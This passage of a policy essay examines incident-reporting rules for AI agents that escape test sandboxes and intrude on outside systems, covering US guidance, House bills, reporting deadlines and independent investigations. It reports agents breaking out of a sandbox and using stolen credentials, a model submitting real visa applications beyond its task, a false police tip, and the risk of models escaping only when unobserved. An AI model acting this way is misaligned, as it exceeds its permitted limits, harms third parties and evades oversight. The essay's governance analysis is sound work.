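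American agencies have since addressed the gap through voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), issued by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October, sets out ten practices for developers of advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". The eighth is to coordinate with affected parties, the ninth to notify the government and the tenth to share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should meet any legal duty to report to CISA and voluntarily send AI-specific details to NIST and NSA.

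The guidance introduces the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The term covers behaviour that ordinary cybersecurity law misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department said its systems were never compromised, but the model had clearly gone beyond its task.

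The definition excludes an agent that follows commands planted by an attacker, because such an agent counts as instructed, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. That makes sense for studying why models misbehave, but a victim needs the same warning whether or not an attacker planted the commands. A developer may need weeks to find out, so it should not wait for the answer before warning anyone.

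An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. As he says, the guidance addresses developers and gives victims few steps to take. NIST does ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, but the guidance is voluntary, which is the greater weakness.

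The White House has used stronger language. Hoefer reports that its new task force on advanced AI said developers must "immediately disclose" incidents and move quickly to remedy harm. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials, so these reports, too, would go to the government. A task force's announcement does not by itself create a legal duty.

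### The bills in Congress

Three bills in the House of Representatives would create federal reporting duties. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) was introduced on 25 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

| Bill | Relevant trigger | Report due | Recipient | Behaviour in tests |
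|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A model tries to gain unauthorised access or evade oversight | 7 days | Commerce Department | Excluded if a test designed to produce it was the sole cause, and it does not indicate similar behaviour in use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Excluded if it occurs in "structured testing" |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control | 72 hours | Commerce Department | Excluded only for deception that a test was designed to produce |

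None of the three bills requires anyone to notify the organisation whose systems an agent entered. The Kill Switch Act requires a developer to notify people outside the company, but only the users and operators of a model that the government has ordered the developer to restrict or shut down.

How a law treats tests could decide whether it covers a case like Hugging Face's. Leaving the sandbox was not part of OpenAI's July test, so the exclusion in the AI Incident Reporting Act probably would not apply. Under the Kill Switch Act, OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did happened during structured testing. The government could reply that breaking into a third party's servers is no longer a test. The bill does not define "structured testing", and its drafters may not have considered the problem, since the text is dated 13 July, three days before the intrusion became public.

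Apart from its reporting duty, the Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after an incident and fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying. This might have shortened the ten days OpenAI took to find every running copy of the persistent model's family. It would not have helped before 20 July because nobody knew which company to order to shut down its models.

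The FRONTIER Act comes closest to covering the July intrusion. Its definition of a critical safety incident largely follows California's but drops the requirement that a loss of control cause injury. The Act does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, and recommends that Congress write this interpretation into the bill. According to the commentary, the bill would also displace the reporting rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. At least as written, this would improve the reporting of intrusions, because the federal duty would be broader than California's and the deadline shorter.

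The summary of the Stop Rogue AI Act in Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) mentions no duty to report an incident. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill would give NIST a year to write standards for securing agents, including tamper-proof logs and a running inventory of the agents on an organisation's systems. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations but mandatory for companies seeking federal contracts. Better logs would help a victim recognise an agent, but an inventory of a company's own agents would not list one from outside. Axios dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, while Gottheimer's office dates it to 9 September.

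Other proposals range from voluntary reporting to new liability:

- House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary NIST programme with a national database of flaws in AI systems.
- Senator Josh Hawley has promised a bill to make companies liable for their agents' attacks, which puts him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).
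- Three Democratic senators have introduced a risk management and security bill, as PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports.

All of these bills look unlikely to pass. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Axios reported that month that AI bills had made little progress, and Common Dreams reported that both President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled they did not want to regulate AI. Bills lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

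### When the deadline starts

All these deadlines depend on what the reporting organisation knows. A victim's deadline runs from when it learns of its own incident, even if it does not know who was responsible. European data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has affected personal data, and they allow a short investigation first.

A developer's notice can therefore start the victim's reporting period. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia early on Thursday 10 September, and staff confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September. Had a 72-hour rule applied, the agency's report would have been due on Sunday 13 September if the email counted as knowledge, or on Friday 18 September if only the confirmation did. The more evidence a developer includes in its notice, the harder it is for the recipient to argue that it did not yet know.

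The developer is in a harder position, because it may know that an agent misbehaved without knowing where the agent went. The reporting period starts on the day the developer discovers the incident under SB 53, and when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement under the Code of Practice. Under either wording, OpenAI's reporting period for the Hugging Face intrusion would have started on 20 July, when its responders found the stolen credentials.

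Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period would begin once the developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If escaping the sandbox counts as loss of control, OpenAI's duty to report would not have depended on knowing about Hugging Face. Its responders found on 5 July that agents had compromised the package store, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The report could not have named Hugging Face as a victim, but OpenAI would have had to describe the loss of control to an outside authority just as it was restarting the tests.

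For the organisation entered, a useful comparison is what would have happened if the three bills' deadlines had applied to notices sent to victims:

| Case | Developer knew | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days | Actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August | By 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 12 August | 15 August | 19 August | 27 August | 10 September |

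OpenAI would have met all three deadlines in the first case but none in the second. Meeting even the longest deadline would have given Services Australia two more weeks' notice.

A reporting deadline that starts when an organisation discovers an incident doesn't limit how long discovery takes. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time had passed before Anthropic detected the tip, which is when such a deadline would have started.

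Lawmakers could instead count the reporting deadline from the day a careful developer would have found the incident. American health privacy rules already treat a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI developers would remove the advantage of not looking for incidents. It would also cause arguments over what a reasonable search of millions of transcripts involves, so a direct duty to monitor agents and keep their logs might work better.

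### Independent investigations

A victim learns from a notice what happened, but finding out why usually takes longer. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of serious incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR staff later took part in the July investigation.

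METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fix addresses it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the most thorough studies, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

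The investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell well short of this. They had no access to the persistent model, so they could explain the agents' goals much better than they could test what would make such a model repeat the behaviour.

METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Neither the full investigation nor the first inquiries are a reason to delay notifying the victim.

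METR's plan also relies on the developer's consent. The Canary Institute's commentary compares this with aviation, where one body collects confidential reports of near-misses and another, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and can compel evidence. The FRONTIER Act would create something like the reporting body, but it gives the officials who receive reports no power to demand documents. The commentary also warns about setting up an investigator without a law behind it. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022, produced a respected report on an intrusion at Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved the board by memo in January 2025, while it was still investigating another major breach.

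### The case for and against mandatory notice

The best argument for a legal duty to notify is that voluntary notice has failed. OpenAI quickly told Hugging Face about an intrusion that was public, but took four weeks to tell Services Australia about one that was not. A developer that discloses promptly also risks lawsuits and bad publicity that a quieter competitor avoids, and a rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage. Only the developer may know about an intrusion, so the victim may never find out unless the developer tells it.

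The main argument against a legal duty to report is that it can make reports less honest. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report against the company that wrote it. Companies might then let lawyers reduce every report to the legal minimum.

The AI Incident Reporting Act tries to solve this by barring the use of a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Courts could still hold the developer liable using information obtained independently. The protection suits an analysis of causes written for a regulator, but it would suit a notice to the victim less well, because a victim should be able to rely in court on the facts of when an agent entered and what it took.

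Penalties could also discourage developers from searching for past losses of control. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A developer that found 80 old losses of control and reported them ten days late could in theory owe $800 million, while one that never searched might lack the facts to form a "reasonable belief" and could owe nothing. Congress could avoid this by being lenient on late reports that come from a developer's own review and penalising failure to monitor instead.

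The Canary Institute's commentary warns that if every escape triggers a report, developers will train their models to stop escaping, but the training might instead produce models that escape only when nobody is watching. A regulator would see fewer reports either way, so a fall in reports would not prove that models had become safer. This risk is a weak reason to leave victims uninformed, because developers would have much the same incentive to train away embarrassing behaviour without any reporting law.

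Further objections are that the duty could cause false alarms and expose weaknesses before they are repaired. A narrow trigger would limit false alarms, and notifying the affected organisation privately would largely avoid the risk of exposure. The duty could apply when a developer reasonably believes that its agent got past another organisation's access controls or used its credentials without permission. The developer would have 72 hours to send a first notice and could correct the details later. A fuller account of the causes could go to a regulator, with protection like that in the AI Incident Reporting Act.

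Such a duty would have covered both Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. It would not help the victim of a criminal running an open-weight model, because only the criminal would have anything to report.
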